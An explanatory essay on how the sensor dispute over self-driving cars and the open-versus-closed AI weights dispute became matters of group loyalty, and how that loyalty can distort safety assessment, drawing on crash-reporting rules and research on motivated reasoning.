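# When technical design choices become political loyalties: effects on safety assessment in self-driving cars and AI models

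## The two design disputes and the loyalties around them

Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about which sensors a car needs. Companies that build AI models disagree about whether to publish a finished model for anyone to download or keep it on their own servers and sell access. Both disputes began among engineers, and both depend largely on questions that measurement could help answer. Over the past decade they have also become matters of allegiance, even for people who build neither technology, some of whom treat a crash report or test result as a win or loss for their side. This affects safety because regulators, buyers and voters rely on the same reports and results to decide which systems to trust.

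Tesla is almost alone on its side of the car dispute. Its camera-only cars use neither radar nor lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and now sells about half a million robotaxi rides a week, uses cameras, radar and lidar. Companies don't divide as neatly in the dispute over AI models, because several publish some of their models and keep others private.

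### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera captures fine detail and colour, so it can tell a red traffic light from a green one, which radar and lidar cannot. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it by comparing either the views of two cameras or successive frames from one. The historian Andrew Miller writes in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that when a car crests a hill and a stopped vehicle comes into view, lidar registers the obstacle at once, while a camera system needs extra time to work out how far away it is. Cameras also perform badly in glare and darkness, and a single leaf can cover a lens.

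Radar measures an object's distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. It also measures the object's speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. Fog, rain and dust hardly affect it. But conventional automotive radar has coarse resolution, so it can detect something large ahead without showing what it is.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture from the times they take to return. It works as well at night as in daylight, but it gives no colour, and rain, snow and fog scatter its pulses. Accounts differ on how well it works in dust. According to Miller, dust in a 2005 desert race could obscure both camera and lidar while radar still detected metal obstacles. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has shown a Phoenix dust storm in which the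 camera image is almost empty but the lidar detects a pedestrian. These accounts can both be right, since dust varies in thickness and lidars have improved in twenty years.

Neither camp disputes much of this physics. In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, stopped taking passengers at 11 p.m. mainly because pets can be hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that the service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025, and that lidar helps most in low light and low contrast. Fred Lambert edits Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that is sharply critical of Musk, but the physics supports his point about lidar. Engineers do disagree about whether a car needs that help to drive safely.

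### The engineering case on each side

Until about 2016, most people in the field thought the matter was settled. Miller traces the consensus to contests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held for driverless vehicles. In 2004 no entrant finished the 142-mile desert course, and the best went 7.4 miles. A year later five vehicles finished. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, carried five laser scanners, a colour camera and two radar antennas. Other entrants had similar equipment, but Stanley's advantage was software that merged the readings into one consistent model of the surroundings. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon University car that won a 2007 contest on mock city streets, carried more than $250,000 worth of sensors.

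Tesla argues that cameras can be enough for a self-driving car because people drive with just their eyes and brain. At a company event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then its senior director of AI, added that people design roads for human sight, with signs, signals and lane markings that convey information visually. Advances in image recognition after 2012 had made the idea much more plausible than it was in the 1990s, when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns ran camera-guided Mercedes sedans across Europe. His system needed several frames to judge a distance, which made it dangerous whenever another car cut in.

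Cost is a large part of the argument and still a real concern, but it matters less as sensors get cheaper. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo vehicle may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, against perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's approach. *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate* (2025), an analysis by the investment firm Contrary Research, gives estimates for 2024 of $12,700 for the sensors on Waymo's fifth-generation car and $400 for those on a Tesla. By March 2025 some Chinese makers were selling lidar units for as little as $200 each.

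Because its sensors are cheap, Tesla can also install them in every car it sells and collect driving data from those cars. Contrary Research put the amount at about 50 billion miles a year, when Waymo had driven 71 million miles in total without a driver. If driving skill grows with data and computing power, as the skill of language models has, the company with the larger fleet should eventually win. But some miles are more useful for training than others. The journalist Timothy Lee, whose objections Contrary Research relays, cites a 2011 experiment in which a program learned a kart-racing game by copying a human player. The program drove well near the centre of the track, where the human had mostly stayed. But after a small error put it in a position its training had barely covered, it made a larger error and drove off the road.

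Musk's most technical argument, which he made in August 2025, is that lidar and radar reduce safety because when they contradict the cameras, the car has to choose between them. But combining two sensors' readings can improve accuracy even when one sensor is worse than the other. If a camera estimates the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 3 metres, a radar has a typical error of 1 metre, and the errors are independent, engineers can weight each reading by the inverse of its squared error. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 1/√(1/3² + 1/1²), or about 0.95 metres, which is slightly better than the radar alone and much better than the camera.

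The arithmetic holds only if the engineers know how each sensor errs. Averaging doesn't help when radar returns an echo from an overhead bridge and the cameras show an open road, because the car has to decide whether there is an obstacle. Miller writes that Tesla's earlier software kept radar as a separate stream with hard overrides. A false echo does most damage in that kind of design. Musk's worry fits it well but fits Waymo's design less well, because Waymo's software encodes each sensor's data and fuses everything into a single view before the car decides anything. Musk conceded part of the point in private messages from May 2021, which Lambert published in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025). He wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would beat vision alone, but that no such radar existed. Lambert also accepts that badly fused sensors add noise.

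Waymo's case is narrower than its supporters sometimes make it. Dolgov grants that cameras alone are enough for a product that assists a driver, or for a car that drives itself about as well as a person. But he argues that they won't make a driverless car far safer than a human driver, because improvement levels off too early. He says each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times the effort of the one before, so fast early progress is weak evidence of how reliable a system will become. He also values redundancy. One Waymo caught a branch that its wipers couldn't remove, and it drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors. These arguments are reasonable, but the claim that improvement will level off is partly a forecast about a competitor's product, and Dolgov's company has committed to the alternative.

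Contrary Research calls the two strategies mutually exclusive, but Miller thinks the dichotomy is breaking down, and he has the stronger case. Waymo needs fewer sensors than it once did and is researching a model that drives from camera images. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, designed its robotaxi to drive safely on cameras alone or on lidar and radar alone. Even Waymo's preference for lasers and radar may be temporary. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports the company's view that they remain the safest way to run robotaxis at scale, at least for now.

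### Level 2, Level 4 and the crash-reporting rule

Tesla and Waymo mostly sell different levels of driving automation, which engineers grade from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged throughout. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, and anyone on board is a passenger. Tesla sells owners a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and Tesla's Austin service is an attempt to reach that level. Tesla hopes to improve its Level 2 system until it becomes Level 4, a route Waymo calls a "false summit", according to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026).

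The distinction determines which crashes the public hears about. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order applies only to the manufacturers and operators that the agency names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. Individual owners don't have to report crashes. The companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end and the outcome was serious enough. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, changed how serious the outcome must be.

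| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report | Report |
| Tow-away and none of the above | Report until June 2025; no report since | Report |
| Property damage only | No report | Until June 2025, any damage. Since then, damage likely to exceed $1,000, or any damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

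A filing by NHTSA (2021) gives the older reporting threshold for automated systems as any injury or property damage. Consumer Reports criticised the agency for dropping Level 2 tow-aways, arguing that it should be strengthening the programme. Companies must report serious crashes within five days and other reportable crashes monthly. They may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written description of what happened. The written description matters most for the public record, since an entry without it rarely shows who was at fault. The agency treats a system as automated whether or not a safety operator is in the car, so the fuller reporting duties also cover a robotaxi with an employee on board.

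Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Without this measure of exposure, crash counts cannot be converted into rates. NHTSA also cautions in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to complain. In the coming years, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes annually from automated systems and 3,704 from Level 2 systems, although millions of cars already have Level 2 equipment. Reporting rules affect these totals, so the totals do not show that Level 2 is the safer technology.

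Public comments in 2026 pointed out that the data lack mileage, and NHTSA declined to add it. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the order is an early-warning mechanism for defects and is not at present meant for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mistake of reading data gathered for monitoring as if they had been designed to rank systems. A fair ranking would need the same definition of a crash, known mileage, similar roads and a suitable baseline for comparison. The public file gives only a count and some circumstances, so readers have to fill in the rest themselves.

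### Open and closed models

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a leading model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and outsiders send requests to it through a website or a programming interface, which lets the owner watch for abuse, block users and change the model.

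"Open" covers a range of practices. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a developer may publish weights without the training data or code, and may attach a licence that restricts use. Meta did both with Llama 2, and the model was not open-source software by the usual definition. But the availability of the weights matters most in the safety dispute.

Opponents of publishing powerful models argue that nobody can take a release back. Once copies exist, the developer cannot patch them all, see who uses them, or stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. If a later test shows that the model helps people break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, it is too late to withdraw it. People can also misuse a closed model, but its owner can respond when they do.

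Supporters of publishing model weights mainly want to prevent a few firms from controlling the only capable models, because those firms would then decide what everyone else may ask, at what price and under whose rules. Published weights also let outside researchers look for flaws, and let a hospital or a small company run a model on its own machines. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that letting proprietary systems mediate what everyone reads is more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones.

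The cases for and against releasing models openly each have a weakness. Paris, Guo and Moon, in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, cite research suggesting that outside audits may not happen, since few independent auditors have the resources to examine a large model. They also note that direct evidence does not yet support some of the claims about misuse. Much of the argument about misuse depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible, and the two camps seldom agree on what to count as existing tools.

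### How camera-only driving became a loyalty

Musk set the tone of the sensor dispute. At the 2019 event he called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was doomed. Karpathy called it a crutch. Two years later Musk called radar a crutch too, while Tesla was still fitting it to cars. Tesla began delivering cars without radar in North America in May 2021, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y (Claims Journal, 2021). The Model S and Model X followed in February 2022, according to Motor Authority. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of the change. Stark Insider's *Tesla Model 3 and Y lose radar* (2021) cited a CNBC report that the cars had lost some safety endorsements because of it, at least temporarily.

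Accounts of what happened next conflict. Miller writes that Tesla quietly brought radar back in late 2023, using a high-resolution unit that feeds its driving software. Electrek describes the cars and the Austin robotaxis as running on cameras alone. Musk's posts support Electrek's version, since in August 2025 he boasted of having turned the radars off to increase safety. Disagreement over such a basic fact about the hardware suggests that the public argument is no longer closely tied to the cars themselves.

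Tesla owners also had a financial stake in whether cameras were enough. In 2016 Tesla announced that every car it built from then on had the hardware for full self-driving, and it sold the software in advance, at one point for $15,000. None of those cars has lidar, so if driverless operation turns out to need it, the buyers paid for something their cars cannot do. Shareholders have even more at stake. Individual investors hold an unusually large part of Tesla's stock, much of the stock's price depends on the expectation of robotaxis, and in November 2025 shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk with a million robotaxis among its targets. An investor may also have spent years defending Tesla's reliance on cameras to friends.

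Tesla then became associated with party politics. Many of its early buyers cared about the climate, while American conservatives were often unenthusiastic about electric cars. In July 2024 Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. He spent more than $250 million on that year's elections and in early 2025 led the new administration's drive to cut the federal government, while protesters gathered outside Tesla showrooms. He fell out with Trump in public that June. Surveys have since found that opinion of Tesla divides by party. Tesla had settled on cameras years earlier and its sensors did not change during this period, so any partisan feeling about the design cannot have come from evidence about how well it works.

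The crash-reporting order became part of the same politics. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the order and that Tesla opposed it. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing, mentions the speculation about repeal. NHTSA kept the order but eased it, and by May 2026 was planning to make it a permanent regulation. Depending on whom they distrust, people can see the easing as a favour to Musk or the order's survival as harassment by regulators.

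People on the other side have loyalties too. Lambert used the word "lying" in his headline about the private messages, and his reports on Waymo's arguments focus on what Tesla's fans and investors should learn from them. But he also obtained and published evidence directly relevant to the question, so he may still be a good source despite being partisan. The messages matter more here than his headline about them.

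### How open weights became a loyalty

The attachment to open models grew out of earlier software movements. In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman began a project to write an operating system that anyone could use, study, change and share, which he defended more on grounds of freedom than of convenience. The open-source movement of the late 1990s kept the practice but argued for it on practical grounds, saying that if enough people read the code, someone will spot the errors. Many AI researchers started their careers in that culture. Paris and colleagues recount that through the 2010s even large companies commonly released their models alongside their research papers.

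Around 2020 the leading companies began to withhold their models' weights. OpenAI, founded in 2015 with a promise of openness, offered GPT-3 only through its own service, and Anthropic later did the same with Claude. Both cited safety, and both also had a product to sell. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, and it too had commercial reasons. A company whose model others build on can shape industry standards, recruit engineers who already know its tools and take in improvements from outsiders. OpenAI later published the weights of some models as well. These decisions closely follow business strategy, which is a reason for caution about any company's account of its principles.

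For most newspaper readers, the dispute over openness in AI is recent. Paris and colleagues studied 223 articles on the subject published in American, French and Chinese newspapers between January 2020 and March 2025, and only 16 appeared before June 2023. They found that the coverage tended to discuss only a handful of models and to present openness as an either-or choice between two camps. Readers who learned of the question this way also learned about the camps at the same time.

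The camps then fought over California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so supporters of open models saw the bill as a disguised ban on such models. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies within the developer's control, but the dispute continued. Meta, known for open models, and OpenAI, known for closed ones, both opposed the bill. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Musk, whose AI company had published a model's weights that March. Anthropic judged, after the amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

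Those camps do not divide along party lines, and they divide only loosely by commercial interest. In the same year, both Lina Khan, the Democratic chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and JD Vance, then a Republican senator, spoke in favour of open models. The loyalty is closer to that of a profession or a movement. Developers who build on open models see restrictions as a threat to their work and independence, while people who worry about catastrophic misuse see open release as reckless. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has said that lobbyists for large companies exaggerate the danger of AI to burden open competitors. Anyone who accepts that charge has a reason to distrust evidence of danger before reading it.

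People have cited rivalry with China, and often the same facts about it, to argue both for and against open-weight models. A White House order of October 2023 asked for a report on such models. When CSET later surveyed the arguments, one worry was that American releases would help Chinese developers keep pace despite limits on their access to computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model good enough to alarm American investors, and press coverage of openness rose steeply. The strongest open models were now Chinese. Some Americans concluded that open weights were a foreign danger. Others concluded that the United States must publish more open models so that the world would not build on China's, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

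In July 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who counts himself among those worried about superintelligent AI, observes that nobody admits to leading the opposing side. Parts of the administration leaned against open weights because of China. Anthropic, which did not sign, backed open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", a condition that fewer models may meet as they improve. Some of the signatories' supporters suspected the AI safety movement of being behind the opposition. Alexander replies that most safety organisations have stayed neutral, as he has. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable but sees little point in fighting them before some smaller disaster has shown why. People in such a dispute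 may therefore attribute a safety finding to an enemy camp that is barely organised.

### Design claims, system claims and distortion

Much of the confusion in both disputes comes from conflating design claims with system claims. A design claim is that one type of design is safer than another, for example that cars with lidar are safer than cars without it. A system claim is that one product, as its owner operates it, is safer than another, for example that Waymo's robotaxis crash less than Tesla's. Evidence for a system claim supports the related design claim less than it appears to.

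Electrek's report of Dolgov's talk treats the companies' crash records as evidence about their sensors. It sets out his argument that cameras reach a ceiling, then states that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers while Waymo's have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, and concludes that the results line up with the ceiling he described. Whether or not these figures are right, the first covers crashes in general and the second only the most serious. Even with perfect figures, the sensors would be one of several differences that could account for part of the gap. Waymo has worked on driverless cars for far longer and maps its streets in detail beforehand. Its software also keeps perception separate from planning, so engineers can tell whether a car misread the road or chose badly, whereas Tesla's uses a single network to go from image to steering command. Evidence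 about the design would have to come from changing the sensors and holding the rest as steady as possible. If Tesla's robotaxis one day matched Waymo's record, that would show that cameras can suffice, but not that adding lidar brings no benefit.

People make that slide for many reasons, including carelessness. From here on, "distortion" means only applying different standards to evidence depending on whom it favours. For example, a reader might reject Tesla's safety figures because Tesla compiled them but accept Waymo's, which Waymo compiled. An objection to company authorship applies to both. The reader may have a better reason, such as that Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, while Tesla's figures for its older Autopilot system come mostly from highways, where crashes are rarer anyway. That standard can be applied to either company. The test of which reason the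 reader is using is whether they would prefer Tesla's figures if the companies exchanged methods. A reader who applies one standard to both camps may still find that most of the evidence favours one of them.

Commercial interest is different from loyalty. Dolgov's company, Waymo, sells rides in cars with lidar, and Musk's company, Tesla, sells cars without it. That is a good reason to check what each man says and what he leaves out, but it does not show that either is wrong or judges evidence unevenly. People with no financial stake can also judge unevenly. Someone who owns no Tesla and no shares may hold Tesla's crash reports to a standard they would never apply to Waymo's.

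Two people can agree on how much an open model would help attackers and how much it would help independent researchers, and still disagree about releasing it because one of them fears concentrated power more. Further tests will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values. However, values can easily distort how people read the evidence too. CSET observes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people rely on the benefits or risks in whatever area they already care about most. Someone who fears concentrated power may fairly give it more weight in the final judgment, but they distort the evidence if they demand a controlled experiment before believing that a model aids attackers and accept an anecdote as proof that it aids defenders.

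## What experiments and surveys show about reading data through group loyalty

In a real dispute, it is hard to tell whether people hold evidence to uneven standards, because the evidence for each side differs in quality. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing a study and changing only its supposed subject while keeping the numbers the same. If people read the numbers correctly when the subject is dull but misread them when it is political, the numbers themselves cannot explain the difference.

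### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2013), tested two explanations for why Americans still disagree about facts that researchers have studied thoroughly. One is that many people understand science and statistics poorly. The other is identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's group. On this second account, the habit makes sense for each individual, because one person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime or policy, but an opinion the group rejects can lose that person friends, trust and sometimes work. If poor understanding is the problem, people who are good with numbers should disagree less than others do, but if loyalty is the problem, their skill won't bring them together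 and may help them defend their side.

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the study in April and May 2013. Each answered a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then read about one invented experiment. In one version, researchers had given a new skin cream to some patients with a rash and not to others. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, reprint the counts:

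| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without percentages, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The right method is to compare rates. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75%) improved, compared with 107 (84%) of the 128 who didn't use it, so patients did better without the cream. Most people first notice 223, the largest number, and comparing it with either of two other counts makes the cream seem to help. It is about three times the 75 users who did not improve, but that comparison ignores the untreated patients, and three-quarters of a group can recover without any cream. It is also about twice the 107 untreated patients who improved, but the treated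 group was more than twice as large.

A second version kept the same counts but swapped the two column headings, so the data showed that the cream helped. The other two versions replaced the patients with cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen. The headings were again swapped between versions, so half of these participants saw a table in which the ban went with less crime, and half saw the opposite.

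Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing, because the researchers had picked counts that would mislead anyone who took either shortcut. When the subject was skin cream, more numerate participants did better and politics made no difference. About three-quarters of the top tenth on the numeracy test answered correctly, but fewer than half of those in the top half did. When the subject was guns, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

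Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare typical liberal Democrats with typical conservative Republicans. Among people who had got seven numeracy questions right, those whose side was favoured by the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose side it hurt. Among people who had got three right, the gap was 25 points. The researchers called this pattern motivated numeracy. It arose because numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was welcome. Highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate ones by 21 points when the table showed the ban raising crime, but by only 3 points when it showed the ban lowering crime. For liberals, the advantage was 32 points when the table showed the ban lowering crime and 11 points when it showed the ban raising crime. The researchers proposed that people stop thinking when the quick answer pleases them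 but look harder when it doesn't, and that those with the skill then discover it is wrong.

There is fairly strong evidence that partisans of every skill level read the table better when it favoured their side. The paper became famous for the claim that skill widens this gap, but that claim rests on a difference of 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

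### Later attempts to repeat it

The claim that people who are better with numbers show more politically motivated reasoning has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) is the largest direct test. Kahan and a co-author had argued that earlier failures to repeat the result came from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original researchers confirmed was good enough, and tested 2,355 people, about twice the original number. They kept the original counts and the subject of gun control, and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

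People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped almost equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the original study's subject, politics had a larger effect on the less numerate half (19 points) than on the more numerate half (about 2 points), although chance could account for the difference.

Other results are mostly negative. Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three studies with mixed findings. In one of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 Democrats and Republicans the same kind of table, on subjects such as masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine. The parties had fought over all of these, but their supporters read the tables about equally well. Fierce public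 argument about a subject therefore does not always lead people to misread data on it. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) found that people's attitudes affected their judgement of two invented studies, but that more numerate participants were more even-handed on one measure.

Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 adults and found no motivated numeracy when they sorted people by political identity. They also showed the counts as shaded lines of equal length, one for each group of cities or patients, so that participants compared proportions instead of raw totals. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, whether the data supported or contradicted a participant's politics. Much of what looks like partisan misreading is difficulty with ratios, which a better display reduces. Crash data can be misread in the same way, because a company with a large fleet can have more crashes but a lower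 crash rate.

### The prior-belief objection

Even the remaining partisan gap may come from people who are trying only to be accurate. They start with different beliefs about the world, and they should take those beliefs into account when they read a study. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about climate change in 2019, pointing out that two people can both want the truth and still respond differently to a report because they trust different sources.

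Suppose two readers each give a new study an even chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one gets it half the time. The first reader is 90% sure that a gun ban reduces crime, and the second is 10% sure. The study finds that the ban increases crime. The first reader would expect that finding from a sound study only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), but from an unsound one half the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, her confidence that the study is sound should fall from 50% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or about 26%. The second reader would expect the finding from a sound study 82% of the time, so his confidence should rise to about 62%. They now disagree about the study's quality, but this is not distortion in the sense used here, because both correctly applied the same rule to different starting beliefs.

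The first reader should still become less sure that the ban works, going from 90% to about 79%. If the finding left her as sure as before, or surer, that would be distortion, because she would be breaking the rule.

The objection can apply even to Kahan's experiment, which asked what the table showed and not whether gun bans work. The table has only one correct reading, but beliefs can reasonably affect how hard people check it, just as a shopkeeper adds up a total again when it looks wrong. Kahan's data contain some evidence of this. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed the ban raising crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and they suggested that many people of all political outlooks expected the ban to fail. If so, expectation alone changed accuracy by about as much as partisanship did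 among the less numerate. Yu and Opfer's results also support this, because motivated numeracy appeared in their data once they sorted people by prior attitude to gun control instead of by party.

Stagnaro and colleagues provide the best evidence that loyalty has an effect beyond prior beliefs. They first asked people for their views on the subject, then controlled for those views in the analysis. This reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1, while agreement with a person's prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. The result weakens the objection that prior beliefs explain the effect of political identity, but doesn't rule it out, because survey answers measure beliefs only roughly and political identity may reflect some of what they miss.

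Researchers can use better designs. One is to give people evidence whose reliability they know, record their beliefs before and after, and compare the change with what Bayes' rule requires. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, did this with political questions and did not find that more analytical people were more biased. Another is to create the loyalty experimentally. Researchers could randomly assign people to teams backing two invented products, about which nobody has any prior belief, and then show everyone the same test results. Any difference in how the teams read the results would have to come from membership. A third is to have people commit to a judgement of the method before they see the result, as scientists do in blind analysis.

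Several older experiments lack these safeguards. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two in which scholars reviewed a manuscript with the same methods but a randomly assigned conclusion. In one, left-leaning psychologists rated the work more highly when it found that student activists had greater well-being than other students. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated the study design more highly when the conclusion favoured left-liberal views. These ratings may reflect bias, but a reviewer who finds a conclusion surprising also has some reason to suspect a hidden flaw, as the first reader did.

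### Many research teams, one dataset

Experts choose how to analyse data as well as how to interpret the result, so their prior views can influence both steps. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody had to produce a striking result. The teams submitted their plans before running their analyses.

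The 71 teams produced 1,253 statistical models, no two identical. A quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, meaning that immigration went with lower support. About 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The teams' written conclusions varied as much. Some teams gave two, making 89 in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that it could not be tested with the data. The teams also differed in how they drew conclusions from their estimates. The share of a team's own estimates that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

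In the original analysis, everything the organisers knew about the researchers, including their expertise, attitudes to immigration and belief in the hypothesis, explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the numerical results. The recorded design choices explained another 2.6%, and about 95% remained unexplained.

Breznau, who had led the original project, and Borjas later argued that this analysis was bound to miss an effect of ideology. It held the teams' design choices constant, which removes any influence that researchers' views have through those choices. They therefore compared teams by their members' views, recorded before the teams began their analysis, on whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Nine teams were anti-immigration, 31 were pro-immigration and the rest were moderate.

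The raw averages hardly differed. The extremes differed more: 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and significant, against 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. After allowing for skill, experience, team size and above all academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau found a clear gap between the two groups' average estimates. It was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the results. Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap:

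- whether to merge the survey questions into one measure
- whether to count immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year
- whether to model differences between countries and years separately
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Two-thirds of the gap is much less than two-thirds of the total disagreement among the estimates, because the model used to estimate the gap, with all its controls, explained only about 7% of the variation in them. Two teams with the same politics could easily reach opposite results.

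The gap may not be real. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reran the analysis and found that it had in effect left out 80 estimates from four teams, which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they restored these estimates, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* attributes the omission to the controls for discipline, which compare teams only within the same category. The categories were so narrow that four teams had no others to be compared with. The post also reports that 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis Auspurg and Brüderl tried showed no significant effect, the exceptions being the original model and two close variants. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas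 and Breznau deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions.

The finding depended heavily on four of the 71 teams, which matters more than whether "error" is the right word. Borjas and Breznau had themselves called their evidence exploratory and warned that nine anti-immigration teams were too few for much precision. The critics have the stronger case on the data so far, though a sample this small could hide a moderate bias.

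The wide spread of results is much better established than any effect of ideology. Vague questions may explain part of the spread. In an earlier project, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and their answers also varied widely. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argue that the main cause was an unclear research question. "Are cars with lidar safer?" is unclear in the same way, because it doesn't specify which crashes count, on which roads, or compared with what. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree sharply about the same crash data, and their disagreement alone would be poor evidence that either was loyal to a side.

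### Whether opinion divides by party

Americans' opinions of Tesla are partly partisan, which shows in what they buy. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), the Yale economists Kenneth Gillingham, Matthew Kotchen and colleagues compared monthly car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties. They estimated that without Musk's political activity, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States, or 1 million to 1.26 million more, between October 2022, when he bought Twitter, and April 2025. The size of the loss is less certain than the fact that sales fell short, because nobody can observe what Tesla would have sold had Musk stayed out of politics.

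The same study found that other companies sold 17% to 22% more electric and hybrid cars as a result, so many of the buyers who avoided Tesla did not object to electric cars. Their choice also doesn't suggest a view about sensors, since hardly any of the alternatives had lidar. Sales data can show that people turned against a company or its owner, but not how they would read its crash reports.

Surveys on driverless cars most clearly show general wariness. When the motoring organisation AAA polled American drivers in early 2025, about six in ten said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% said they would trust one. Totals like these do not show whether opinion differs by party. They also cover the technology as a whole, so they cannot separate distrust of cameras from distrust of self-driving cars in general.

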